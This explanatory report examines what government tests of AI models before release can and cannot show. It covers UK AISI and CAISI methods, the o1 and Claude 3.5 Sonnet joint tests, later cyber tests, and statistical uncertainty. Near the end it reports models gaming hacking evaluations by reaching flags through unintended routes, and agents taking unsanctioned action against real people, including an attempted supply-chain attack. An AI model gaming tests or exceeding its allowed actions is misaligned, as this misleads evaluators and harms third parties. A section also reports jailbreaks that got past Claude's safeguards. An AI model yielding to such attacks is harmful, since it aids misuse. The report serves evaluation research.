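# The limits of government capability tests on AI models before release

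## What a government test before release measures

A pre-deployment evaluation is a test of an artificial intelligence model before its developer releases it. Most of the models tested are large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text to write prose and computer code and can, with some added software, operate a computer on their own. Developers run these tests themselves, and since late 2023 government institutes, chiefly in the United Kingdom and the United States, have also tested some of the most capable models, called frontier models. The institutes do this largely to find out whether a model could help someone break into computer systems or make a biological or chemical weapon.

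A government test before release measures what one model does on a chosen set of tasks, with the tools and time the testers give it. A skilled user with better tools and more time may get the same model to do more, and it is hard to say how much more.

### The institutes and their agreements

The British institute came first. The government launched it as the AI Safety Institute at the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its mission, according to its founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, is to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and this report uses "UK AISI" for both names.

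Its American counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which Carvao (2025) read as a change in emphasis "from safety to secure innovation". In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, though its published test reports carry the earlier names. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the center's duties, which include unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security, with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the main examples.

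Both institutes depend on voluntary agreements with developers. The American institute signed its first, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. CAISI later renegotiated them, and in May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The British institute's arrangements include voluntary collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI, a research memorandum with Google DeepMind and a partnership with Microsoft, according to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*. The two institutes also agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly.

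Since June 2026 the United States has had a second track for government testing, under Executive Order 14409. National security agencies measure models' hacking abilities through a classified process, and the government asks developers for early access to models that pass a secret threshold. The director of the National Security Agency sets that threshold and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the lack of any outside check on this arrangement. The White House settled the details of the voluntary tests in August but had not published them by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Most of what outsiders know about government testing therefore comes from the two institutes.

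### An evaluation from start to finish

UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) describes how the institute's staff do much of their work before the model arrives. They write the tasks, the scoring rules and a draft of the results report, including the kind of headline statement they expect to make. They call this preregistration, and they do it because testers have little time to check their work when a release date is close. They leave only the final prompts and settings until they have the model, since those depend on how it behaves.

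The developer then gives the testers access to a version of the model, which may differ from the one the public later gets. UK AISI asks for a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests, alongside the version meant for release. It also wants regular talks with the developer's engineers and the means to train the model further. NIST reports that American developers frequently supply models with weakened safeguards or none. Testers use these versions because a refusal to answer a question about a pathogen doesn't show whether the model could answer it.

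UK AISI chooses what to test for by looking for the largest potential harms and for areas where a government has knowledge that others lack. In 2024 it chose chemical and biological misuse, cyberattack, effects on society, and systems that act with little human direction. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model on biology, cybersecurity, and software and AI development.

Within each domain the testers run capability evaluations, which test what a model can do rather than how it tends to behave or how well its developer has safeguarded it. The simplest are lists of questions, such as which of four changes to a laboratory protocol would rescue a failed experiment. Agent tasks, such as finding a password on a practice server, take more work to build because the testers need a scaffold, the software around the model that lets it use tools and take many steps. The scaffold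 sends the model a description of the task and the tools, and the model writes a command. The scaffold runs the command on an isolated machine and sends the output back to the model with the record of everything so far. This repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a set limit. In the o1 test, the tools included a command line, a Python interpreter and, for security tasks, a program for taking compiled software apart.

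Many of the security exercises are capture-the-flag tasks, in which the solver has to find a hidden string (such as "flag-7Q2X") that only a successful break-in would reveal. A computer can score thousands of attempts without a human judge by comparing each submitted string with the correct one.

The result depends a good deal on the allowance, which testers often set as a token budget, the largest number of tokens (short pieces of text) that a model may use on one attempt. An agent with a budget of one million tokens must stop once it has used them, and the attempt counts as a failure even if the next command would have uncovered the flag. The number of tokens used is also a common measure of test-time compute, the computation a model uses while it works on a task. Some tests cap the number of messages instead. US AISI, for example, allowed o1 up to 100 messages per attempt on its security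 tasks.

Before running the full set of tasks, US AISI and UK AISI tested o1 on a small "development set" and read the results by hand, looking for faults unrelated to the model's ability. They changed prompts and test environments to remove those faults, then ran the full set. Some faults remained, so the staff went back to the development set, made further fixes, ran the full set again and reported the results of that second run.

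This repair work is part of elicitation, the effort to get a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, software or further training. For example, a model might work out the right command but wrap it in the wrong punctuation, so the scaffold cannot run it and the model scores zero. If the testers add a line to the prompt about the expected format, the same model solves the task. Elicitation can also inflate a score if the testers tune their prompts on the tasks they later score. UK AISI therefore keeps practice tasks separate from scored tasks.

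Testers try to measure a model's capability ceiling, the best performance that a skilled and well-resourced user could get from it. They cannot observe the ceiling directly. They can only try to raise the model's score until it stops improving, which may happen because they have run out of ideas or time. UK AISI acknowledged in 2024 that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim results close to the ceiling.

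Because a model's output varies from one attempt to the next, testers usually run each task several times. Pass@k is the share of tasks that the model solves in at least one of k attempts. If a model gets ten attempts at each of four tasks, and solves one task every time, another once, and the other two never, its Pass@10 is 2/4, or 50%. Its average success rate on a single attempt is 11/40, or 27.5%. If attempts are independent and the model has a chance p of solving a task on each one, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a 10% chance per attempt becomes about 65% over ten. US AISI and UK AISI used Pass@k for tasks where a user can easily check whether an attempt worked and try again. The single-attempt rate is probably the better guide for an intruder whose first failed attempt sets off an alarm.

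Testers can also express a result as a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. If a model succeeds on half of the tasks that take an expert an hour, and on fewer of the longer ones, its 50% time horizon is one hour. Its 80% time horizon will be shorter, perhaps fifteen minutes.

Answers to open-ended questions can't be graded by matching a string, so UK AISI has a second language model grade them using a marking scheme written by domain experts, and checks its marks against those of human experts. Staff and outside specialists also read transcripts, the full logs of what a model wrote and did. A transcript may show that an agent failed because a tool timed out, or that it found the flag by a shortcut the task's designer had overlooked. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the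 National Institutes of Health, among others, assisted US AISI with the o1 test, according to US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

A score of 40% means little on its own, so testers compare it with the scores of earlier models and of people, who may be experts or novices depending on the threat being assessed. Both comparisons are imperfect, because a scaffold may suit one model better than another, and people's scores depend on how much time they had, whether they could use the internet and whether they had an incentive to try hard.

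How thoroughly a model is tested depends on the results of quick initial tests. Under the pilot scheme that UK AISI described in 2024, automated tests come first and take days. A worrying or surprising result leads to manual testing, with elicitation tailored to the model, and then perhaps several weeks of probing by experts. The institute acknowledged that if the quick tests miss an ability, the more thorough testing may never start.

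The last step is a report to the developer. OpenAI received the initial findings on o1 before it released the model. The public may see less, or nothing. UK AISI publishes a selection of its results, and the American center has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

### Ability, safeguards and risk

A capability test measures what a model can do with its safeguards off, such as whether it can write a working attack on a common piece of server software. Testers study separately whether a member of the public could get that attack from the released product. They do this by trying to get past the safeguards, which include the model's training to refuse and the filters the developer puts around it. The two results can differ widely, because a very capable model may have strong safeguards and a weak model may have none.

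Neither result is enough to judge risk, which also depends on who might want to use the attack, what else they would need, whether the model helps them more than a search engine already does, and how quickly defenders would patch the software. Studies of human uplift, in which people attempt a task with the model or with existing tools such as web search, answer some of these questions. They are slow and expensive, and for the worst harms testers must use harmless stand-in tasks and then need evidence that these resemble the real ones. UK AISI wrote that it could not turn evaluation results into risk assessments without detailed modelling of the paths to harm.

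### Why the institutes do not certify models as safe

UK AISI ruled out certification from the start. Its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (February 2024) states that the goal "is not to designate any system as 'safe'". The institute described itself as a secondary check, not a regulator, and left responsibility for release with the developers. That October, it explained that the science was "too nascent" for independent evaluations to serve as certification, by which it meant confident assurance that a particular system is safe. The joint report on o1 contains a similar disclaimer. In the United States, the June 2026 executive order similarly disclaims any authority to create licensing or preclearance requirements for models, according to Alston Privacy's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*.

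The scientific reason would apply even if the law were different. Testers know a model can do a task once it has solved it, but a failure shows only that the model failed with the scaffold, budget and prompts they used. A safety certificate would have to rely on failures, which are incomplete evidence in five ways.

A government test before release measures one version of the model. The version of o1 that the institutes tested had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, and the testers expected that a version better tuned for tool use might score higher. To gain time, UK AISI has considered doing most of its testing on an earlier "proxy" model, but it is an open question how similar the proxy must be to the released model.

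A government test also covers only parts of some domains. UK AISI found that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a low score in one area doesn't mean the model is weak in the others.

Test results also depend on how much effort the testers put in. For o1, the institutes spent significantly less on each task than paying a person to do it would have cost, and they warned that their results might therefore understate the model's ability. After release, the model has far more users than it had testers, and they have months to find better techniques.

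A test also measures a system only as it was on the test date. A developer can add web search or a longer memory to a model already on sale, and an outside programmer can publish a better scaffold. After either change, the old score describes a system that people no longer use. UK AISI proposed new tests after such changes, as part of a programme that would cover a model's whole life.

Finally, the methods are still being developed, as they were at the time of the 2024 statements. Early in 2026 CAISI asked for comments on draft guidance for automated tests. NIST's announcement of the draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, described consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge". In July the international network of government institutes published a best-practice document for automated evaluations, NAAIMES (2026), which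 covers the process from choosing objectives through elicitation experiments to debugging. It does not cover expert probing or studies of human uplift.

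## The published joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

Late in 2024 the American and British institutes published two technical reports on models they had tested together before release. One covers an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October, and the other covers OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. Newer models have since superseded both, so the scores don't show what AI can do now. The reports still matter because the institutes recorded in detail how faulty software, short deadlines and limited spending affected their results.

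Anthropic and OpenAI each saw the first findings before releasing their models. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a public web summary of the Claude test, appeared four weeks after the model's release, and the o1 results were published about two weeks after o1's release.

### The disclaimer on the o1 report

In the disclaimer where US AISI and UK AISI decline to call o1 safe, they also limit what readers may conclude from the scores. They tested a pre-release version in only three domains, and an updated version might give different results. They call their findings preliminary and "a partial assessment of model capabilities at a particular point in time", made with methods that were still changing quickly. The test did not collect the information needed to judge how likely or how serious a harm would be.

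The disclaimer also covers comparisons between models. The institutes ran o1 alongside four reference models (OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o, and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet), but they warned that the scores were not a reliable way to rank the five. One reason they gave was that most of the tests allowed each model the same number of attempts and messages whatever it cost to run, although a user can often get more out of a cheap model by running it more times.

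### Repairs to an early version of o1

The early version of o1 had faults in tool calling and output format, so the testers had to adapt their own software to it. They rewrote prompts and added simple mechanisms that let the agent recover from errors. The published results come from the second full run, after two rounds of repairs.

Even so, the institutes thought that a version of o1 better tuned for tools might score higher, and the results of one test suggest how large the difference could be. In Bugged Tools, an agent answers questions using tools that may be faulty, and has to notice when they are. o1 succeeded on 24% of its attempts, while the older o1-preview succeeded on 73%. Yet o1 beat o1-preview on questions that required browsing the web, by 50% to 44% on the easiest set and 44% to 33% on the next. This pattern is odd for a newer model, and trouble with tool calls is a plausible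 cause of the drop on Bugged Tools, but the institutes do not explain it.

### The American hacking test of o1

US AISI used Cybench, a public collection of 40 capture-the-flag tasks that Stanford researchers drew from four professional-level competitions. Each model had ten attempts at each task, with up to 100 messages per attempt.

o1's Pass@10 was 45%, or 18 tasks, against 35%, or 14 tasks, for the best reference model. Whether a lead of four tasks could be luck is a question for statistics. o1 solved every task that any of the other models solved and three more, all in cryptography. It solved one of those three on every attempt, another on three attempts out of ten, and the last only once. With one attempt per task, the testers would probably have missed two of the three.

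US AISI also looked at how success rose with the number of messages. With only a few messages, o1 was no more efficient than the best of the other models, but its success rate kept rising after theirs had levelled off. The limit of 100 messages may therefore have lowered o1's score more than theirs.

In the Claude test a month earlier, US AISI and UK AISI had found that cutting the allowance from 100 messages to 50 lowered Claude's success rate by less than 1%, and they suggested that raising it above 100 might have only a modest effect. That may well have been true of Claude, but the o1 result shows that a limit suited to one model may not suit the next.

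None of the five models solved any of the 16 tasks that took the fastest human team more than 75 minutes. The longest of these took the first team to solve it almost 25 hours. US AISI treated these times as only a rough measure of difficulty, partly because the competitions allowed teams of different sizes.

### The British hacking test of o1

UK AISI chose 47 tasks. Security specialists inside and outside the institute wrote 32 of them privately, which makes those tasks less likely to have appeared in a model's training data. The other 15 came from a public competition. Reviewers rated each task by the skill it required. A "technical non-expert" might be a software engineer who knows little about security, an apprentice has one to three years of professional experience, and a practitioner has three to ten. The higher levels are expert and two levels of nation-state attacker.

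On tasks at the technical non-expert level, o1's Pass@10 was 79%, compared with 90% for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the same joint exercise, o1 therefore did better than Sonnet on the American tasks but worse on the British ones. UK AISI judged o1 to be within the margin of error of the best reference models in the separate areas of hacking it examined.

US AISI and UK AISI reported o1's apprentice-level score as 46% in their summary of the cyber findings but as 36% in the results section. They gave the best reference model's score as 46% in both places. The lower figure for o1 is probably right, because they also used it in their web summary of the o1 test.

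Even the lower figure doesn't fit the 13 apprentice tasks counted in the results section. Four successes would make 31%, and five would make 38%. Five out of 14 would make 36%, and the Claude test the month before had 14 apprentice tasks, so the authors may have mixed up two versions of the task list. They also report a Pass@10 of 60% on three operating systems tasks, where the only possible scores are 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%. These errors are small, but each apprentice task is worth almost eight percentage points, so one or two tasks decide whether o1 looks equal to Claude or clearly behind it.

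### What the o1 test left out

UK AISI divides hacking into nine areas of skill, but it ran no automated tests of social engineering (tricking people into giving access) or knowledge about critical national infrastructure. Only two tasks involved malicious code. The tests also missed parts of the areas they covered, such as attacks on Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts on a company network.

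Most of the tasks were at the two lowest skill levels. A few required a practitioner's skill and two an expert's, and none reached the level of a nation state. UK AISI explained that tasks at that level are inherently hard to prepare because state attackers are so sophisticated and well resourced. The shortage of hard tasks probably made little difference for o1, since it already failed more than half of the apprentice tasks. The missing areas were a more serious gap, because a model's skill varies so much between areas.

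The British testers also tried only one type of agent and did not adapt it to particular tasks, although they knew of other designs that might have improved the model's results. The report's margins of error reflect the choice of tasks, and the institutes warned that these margins do not show how much the results might change with a different agent.

UK AISI also did not have experts work through the hacking tasks with o1, as it had with Claude. In one case it relied instead on earlier tests of an older model, o1-preview, which had been able to warn a user that a technique might set off a security alarm and to advise on avoiding detection. UK AISI wrote that o1 probably had the same ability. That is a fair guess because the models are closely related, but UK AISI did not measure the ability in o1.

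UK AISI stated that it could not assess the ceiling of o1's capabilities because of time constraints and other limits. It wrote that more time would have allowed further elicitation and manual probing.

Both institutes also spent far less on each task than a person would have cost, which may have affected one of the biology results. US AISI asked o1 each of 33 questions about molecular cloning twenty times and scored its most common answer. This brought o1 level with human experts, whereas its single answers had fallen short of them. US AISI did not do the same for its 600 questions on DNA and protein sequences because of the cost. o1 was already close to expert level on those questions, so repeated answers might have changed the conclusion.

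Most of these biology questions were multiple choice. When US AISI turned some of the sequence questions into open-ended ones, scores generally fell, though many of the wrong answers were off by one, such as 380 where the answer key had 379. US AISI remained uncertain what its biology scores meant for real-world risk without laboratory studies of people using the model. UK AISI did not publish its biology findings.

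In software and AI development, o1 did no better than the other models. It succeeded on 50% of its attempts at UK AISI's software engineering tasks, compared with 67% for the upgraded Claude. UK AISI had not read every transcript in this part of the test and warned that some good solutions might have failed because of minor formatting errors.

### The test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The Claude report has nearly the same disclaimer. The testing process was similar, except that staff did one full run and then fixed a few faults that the results revealed.

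UK AISI reported that changes to its testing system had caused the Python tool to time out, and that the agent had trouble because the testers had stored the target machine's name in a system variable instead of giving it in the prompt. Fixing these two problems raised Claude's score, so UK AISI suggested that further improvements might be possible. In some other attempts, the agent had found the flag but submitted it in the wrong format because the prompt was ambiguous. Staff identified these attempts by hand and counted them as correct.

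In the software tests, the agents had not attempted some tasks the intended number of times, and the label "incomplete" could mean that either the agent or the equipment had failed. UK AISI thought it had dealt with most of these cases, but it could not rule out that a few technical failures still counted against the models.

Claude solved 90% of the technical non-expert tasks and 36% of the apprentice ones, compared with 82% and 29% for the best reference model. On Cybench it solved 32.5%, slightly fewer than the best reference model's 35%. The institutes deliberately tuned their agents mainly for the two versions of Claude to avoid missing a jump in dangerous ability, but they acknowledged that this could create arbitrary differences between models.

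UK AISI also had experts step in on three hacking tasks to see how much help Claude needed. In one, Claude had to break into a website by tampering with a cookie, the small file that tells the site who is logged in. It sometimes identified the right weakness but couldn't exploit it. The experts then gave it the correct strategy and an outline of the program, but Claude still couldn't write a working attack. This is stronger evidence of weakness than failing without help, because it shows that Claude needed more than a hint, but three tasks are too few to support a wider claim.

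The institutes also tested Claude's safeguards, which they did not do in the o1 report. US AISI found that Claude complied with most harmful requests when given variants of publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. UK AISI reused an attack it had tuned on the previous version of Claude. On a public set of harmful requests, the new version complied with 78% on the first try and with 98% at least once in five tries. A simple template aimed at agents raised compliance with harmful tasks from 13% to 84%.

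UK AISI concluded that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person. The short testing window does little to weaken that conclusion, since the attacks worked and more time could only have turned up others. A low score on a hacking test is less conclusive, because more time might have raised it. The institutes added that a developer has other ways to prevent misuse, which they had not examined.

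UK AISI did not publish its biology findings on either Claude or o1, so the published biology results all come from the American tests. In those tests, Claude scored well below human experts on three of five question sets, about the same as them on one, and slightly above them on the set about DNA and protein sequences, where it had software tools.

### One model with two sets of scores

The institutes tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet twice within a few weeks because it was also a reference model in the o1 test. Its scores differed between the two tests.

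| Test of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | November 2024 report | December 2024 report |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, Pass@10 | 32.5% | 35% |
| UK hacking tasks, technical non-expert, Pass@10 | 90% | 90% |
| UK hacking tasks, apprentice, Pass@10 | 36% (14 tasks) | 46% (13 tasks) |
| MLAgentBench, average score | 57% | 49% |

The change on Cybench is one more task solved. The rise at apprentice level is also about one task, and the list of tasks changed between tests.

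The fall on MLAgentBench is harder to explain by chance. In this test an agent tries to improve a machine learning program, and 100% stands for the best human result. The older Claude's score fell even further, from 46% to 30%, while GPT-4o's hardly changed. US AISI had changed the rules between the two tests. In November it allowed each attempt 60 messages and, in theory, ten hours. In December it allowed 100 messages but only two hours of computing time for the agent's tools. Training a model takes time, so the shorter limit may have hurt the two Claudes, though the institutes do not discuss the change.

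The December average also seems to leave out one of the nine tasks, predicting house prices. The results table has only eight rows, and the published average matches those eight. This can't explain the drop, because leaving out house prices would have raised Claude's November score slightly, to 58%.

### Limits stated in later government tests

By 2026 the models were far stronger, and UK AISI had built much harder tests. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. In UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. UK AISI also ran it on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of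 ten attempts.

UK AISI cautioned that the simulated network used for this result had no defenders and lacked security tools that real networks often have, and that the model was not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. The institute therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but that it "cannot say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended ones. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens. Scores were still rising at that limit, and UK AISI expected them to rise further with more tokens.

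A second simulation, "Cooling Tower", centres on operational technology, the computers that run physical machinery. Mythos Preview failed to complete it. UK AISI said this did not show that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because the model had got stuck in the office-network part.

That caution soon proved sensible, when UK AISI received a newer checkpoint, a version saved later in the model's development. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that the newer version finished The Last Ones in six attempts out of ten and Cooling Tower in three. The 2024 disclaimers had warned that an updated version might give different results, and in this case the newer version completed an exercise that the earlier one had failed.

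The May post also reported time horizons for hacking, but a shortage of hard tasks, which had hardly mattered for o1, had become a main limit on what UK AISI could measure. The institute limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task and used a simple scaffold, partly to compare new models with old ones. It acknowledged that this understates what they can do. Without the limit, models succeeded so often that it could not calculate a time horizon. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time. The longest was 12 hours, so UK AISI could not tell at what length the model would start to fail. It had timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

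In July 2026 the two institutes worked together again, testing a Chinese model that was already public. Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to let anyone download the model by 27 July. The institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. They ran only some of their hacking tests because of the way the model was hosted. Their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability rests on one benchmark of 41 tasks, all about turning known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. They gave this estimate a wider margin of error than their estimates for other models.

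Kimi K3 did not run its own code on the target in any of those 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. It finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. The institutes repeated the warning about the lack of defenders and added that, unlike a real network, the exercise contains a path to success that its designers put there deliberately. UK AISI planned to test Kimi K3 more broadly, as it had other downloadable models, once Moonshot published the full model.

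Most of these limits would make a model look weaker than it is, or leave its ability against real defences unknown, but cheating can make it look stronger. In July UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. If a model reaches the flag by a route the designers did not intend, it may get credit for a skill it never used.

Safety during the tests has also become a constraint. In August 2026, UK AISI disclosed that agents in a routine hacking test had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5, a later model than Mythos Preview, had attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on. The institute had given the agents internet access so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker. It paused its riskiest hacking tests. According to UK AISI's *Building a more secure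 environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it could resume most of its testing around the start of October, with live monitoring and tighter control of internet access. The new controls make another incident less likely, but they may also give the agents less freedom than a real attacker would.

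## What a finite number of tasks and attempts can show

A success on a test task proves that the model can do the task under the test conditions, but a failure may only mean that the testers allowed too few attempts or put too little work into the prompts and tools. Testers can use statistics to estimate the chance that more attempts would have changed the result, but not to distinguish inadequate prompts and tools from inability, because both produce failures however often the run is repeated.

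### Repeated attempts at one task

If a model has a chance p of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts, called Pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k, because (1 − p)^k is the chance of failing every time. A model with a true success rate of 26% would still fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time, since 0.74^10 is about 0.05. Testers who see no success in ten attempts can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 26%. This upper limit falls to about 3% after 100 straight failures and 0.3% after 1,000.

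Low success rates matter when a user can try many times. Suppose a model solves a certain task on 0.3% of its attempts. Testers who made ten attempts would see no successes 97% of the time (0.997^10), but a user who made 1,000 attempts would get at least one success about 95% of the time. An attacker who could make that many attempts and easily check the results would probably succeed at a task the testers had recorded as a failure.

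Chance affected the o1 score in the same way. If o1's true success rate was 10% on the Cybench task it solved only once, ten new attempts at that task would all fail 35% of the time. In those cases, its Pass@10 would have been 42.5% instead of 45%.

Failures on many tasks are stronger evidence than failures on one. o1 failed all 160 attempts at the 16 hardest Cybench tasks, which puts its average success rate on those tasks below about 2%. Its rate on a single task could still be as high as 26% if its rates on the others were close to zero.

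All these figures assume that attempts are independent and have the same chance of success. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that this excludes methods that learn from earlier attempts, such as repairing code after reading an error message or rewording a jailbreak after a refusal. A user who adapts after each failure may therefore do better than the formula predicts.

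### The error in a score on 40 tasks

A test score also depends on which tasks the test includes. US AISI and UK AISI estimated the resulting standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the results across the N tasks by √(N − 1). For o1's score of 45% on the 40 Cybench tasks, the standard error is √(0.45 × 0.55 / 39), or about 8 percentage points. The institutes' error bars extend one standard error above and below the score, which makes them roughly 68% confidence intervals. The usual 95% interval is about twice as wide and runs from 29% to 61%.

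Repeating the same tasks does little to reduce the standard error of a model's success rate. o1 succeeded on 34.5% of its 400 attempts at Cybench tasks. If those attempts had been independent, the standard error would have been 2.4 points, but the institutes reported 7.1. The error was larger because attempts at the same task tend to end the same way. Of the 40 tasks, o1 solved 13 on all ten attempts and failed 22 on all ten. Testers who want to halve the error need about four times as many tasks.

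### Comparing two models

The best reference model scored 35% on Cybench, ten points below o1. One way to judge the gap is to treat the two scores as independent, as if each model had faced its own random set of 40 tasks. The standard error of the difference is then √(8.0² + 7.6²), or about 11 points, which is larger than the gap. The 95% interval runs from 12 points in the reference model's favour to 32 points in o1's. Under the same assumption, each model would need about 190 tasks for a ten-point gap to be twice its standard error.

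Both models faced the same tasks, so comparing them task by task is more informative. They had the same result on 36 of the 40 tasks, which gives no evidence about which model is better. o1 solved the other four and the reference model solved none of them. If the models were equally able, each of those four tasks would be equally likely to favour either model, and the chance that all four would favour the same one would be 2 × (1/2)^4, or 0.125 (a two-sided sign test). By convention, researchers treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant. To reach that here, o1 would have had to solve six tasks that the reference model failed, and fail none that the reference model solved.

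In that test, o1 solved four more of these 40 tasks. Neither comparison shows that it would do better on new tasks of the same kind. The comparisons also don't show that the models are equally good, because a test this small could easily miss a real difference.

Pairing matters more for the comparison with GPT-4o, which solved 11 tasks, all among the 18 that o1 solved. If the two scores are treated as independent, the gap of 17.5 points is only 1.6 standard errors. The sign test on the seven tasks that only o1 solved gives a p-value of 0.016, which would be good evidence that o1 is better if this were the only comparison. But there were four reference models, and each added comparison makes it more likely that at least one will look significant by luck. A common correction for four comparisons lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.0125, which this result narrowly misses.

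### What the error bars leave out

The standard error treats the tasks as a random draw from a larger pool and measures only how much the score would vary from one draw to another. The Cybench tasks came from four hacking competitions, so the error bars suggest how o1 might do on other tasks from similar competitions. They don't account for the differences between a competition puzzle and a company's network. The calculation also treats the tasks as unrelated, but the three tasks that only o1 solved were all in cryptography and may have depended on a single skill.

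In the British hacking test, one task can count towards several areas of skill. An exercise about escaping from a "chroot jail", a walled-off part of a computer's file system, counts towards exploitation, networking and operating systems. A model that is good at networking but poor at exploitation would fail it, which would lower its networking score. Scores for different areas therefore rest partly on the same evidence.

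The error bars show only part of the uncertainty. Poor agent design can lower a model's results on every task without widening them. A task that a bug makes impossible is hard to distinguish from a very hard one by the scores, because every model fails it on every attempt and loses 2.5 points. US AISI fixed bugs in some of the Cybench tasks before using them. A domain with no tasks has no score and so no error bar. Adding more tasks of the same kind would narrow the error bars without reducing any of these errors.

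NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026, distinguishes two quantities that testers often report as one. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the fixed set of questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider set of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy have a larger error because they also depend on which questions happened to be included in the test. NIST analysed results from 22 models and found that some pairs may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Generalized accuracy is more relevant to security because attackers aren't limited to the questions in the test.

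NIST also estimated how difficult each question in GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, was for the models. These estimates were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels. UK AISI sorts its hacking tasks by the human skill they require. If those skill levels are also only weakly related to how difficult the tasks are for models, an "apprentice-level" score is a poor guide to which other tasks a model could do. NIST's evidence comes from science questions, however, so it may not apply to hacking.

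### Better statistics for small tests

Many AI developers publish scores without error bars. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows how to calculate them with standard statistical methods. These methods rely on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results follows a bell curve across repeated samples.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, replied that such error bars are usually too narrow for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. They simulated 80,000 tests of 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions, each with a known true success rate, and counted how often the calculated interval contained that rate. The usual 95% intervals contained it 92.5% of the time at 100 questions, and less often in smaller tests.

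The usual formula fails when a model solves nothing. For o1 on the 16 hardest Cybench tasks, it gives a score of 0% with an error of zero. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, an older method made for pass-or-fail results. By that method, o1 could solve up to 19% of tasks like these within ten attempts. The choice of method matters much less for middling scores. For o1's 18 tasks out of 40, the Wilson interval runs from 31% to 60%, close to the usual one.

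They also recommend Bayesian methods, which start from a stated assumption about the likely success rate, called a prior, and update it with the results. These methods let testers state directly how probable it is that one model is better than another. If testers assume that every success rate is equally likely beforehand and treat the Cybench scores as independent, the probability that o1 is better than the best reference model is about 82%. An official would probably find that more useful than being told that a difference is "not significant".

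Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) at UK AISI present Bayesian software in *HiBayES* for evaluations with little data. Its hierarchical models group attempts by task and tasks by domain, and estimate success rates at all these levels together. An extreme score in a domain with few tasks is probably partly luck, so the software moves it towards the results from the other domains. The researchers say this method, called partial pooling, gives stable estimates from fewer than 20 data points.

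In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions. Pooling the answers gives about 78%, because most of the questions tested reasoning. A hierarchical model estimated overall performance as midway between the two scores, with an interval wide enough to include both.

In another example, AI models attempted each of the 165 agent tasks in GAIA ten times per setting. On most tasks, a model passed either all ten attempts or none. A statistical model that gave each task its own success rate fitted these results better than one that did not. Because success rates between zero and one were uncommon, ten failures are somewhat more informative than the 26% limit alone. Such rates do occur, though, as with o1's single success on a Cybench task.

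The drawback of partial pooling for safety testing is that it assumes domains are similar enough for results in one to be evidence about another. If a model is unusually good at one dangerous skill and the test has only a few tasks for it, pooling will make that skill look more ordinary. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of prior is subjective, but reply that testers state it openly, so others can criticise it.

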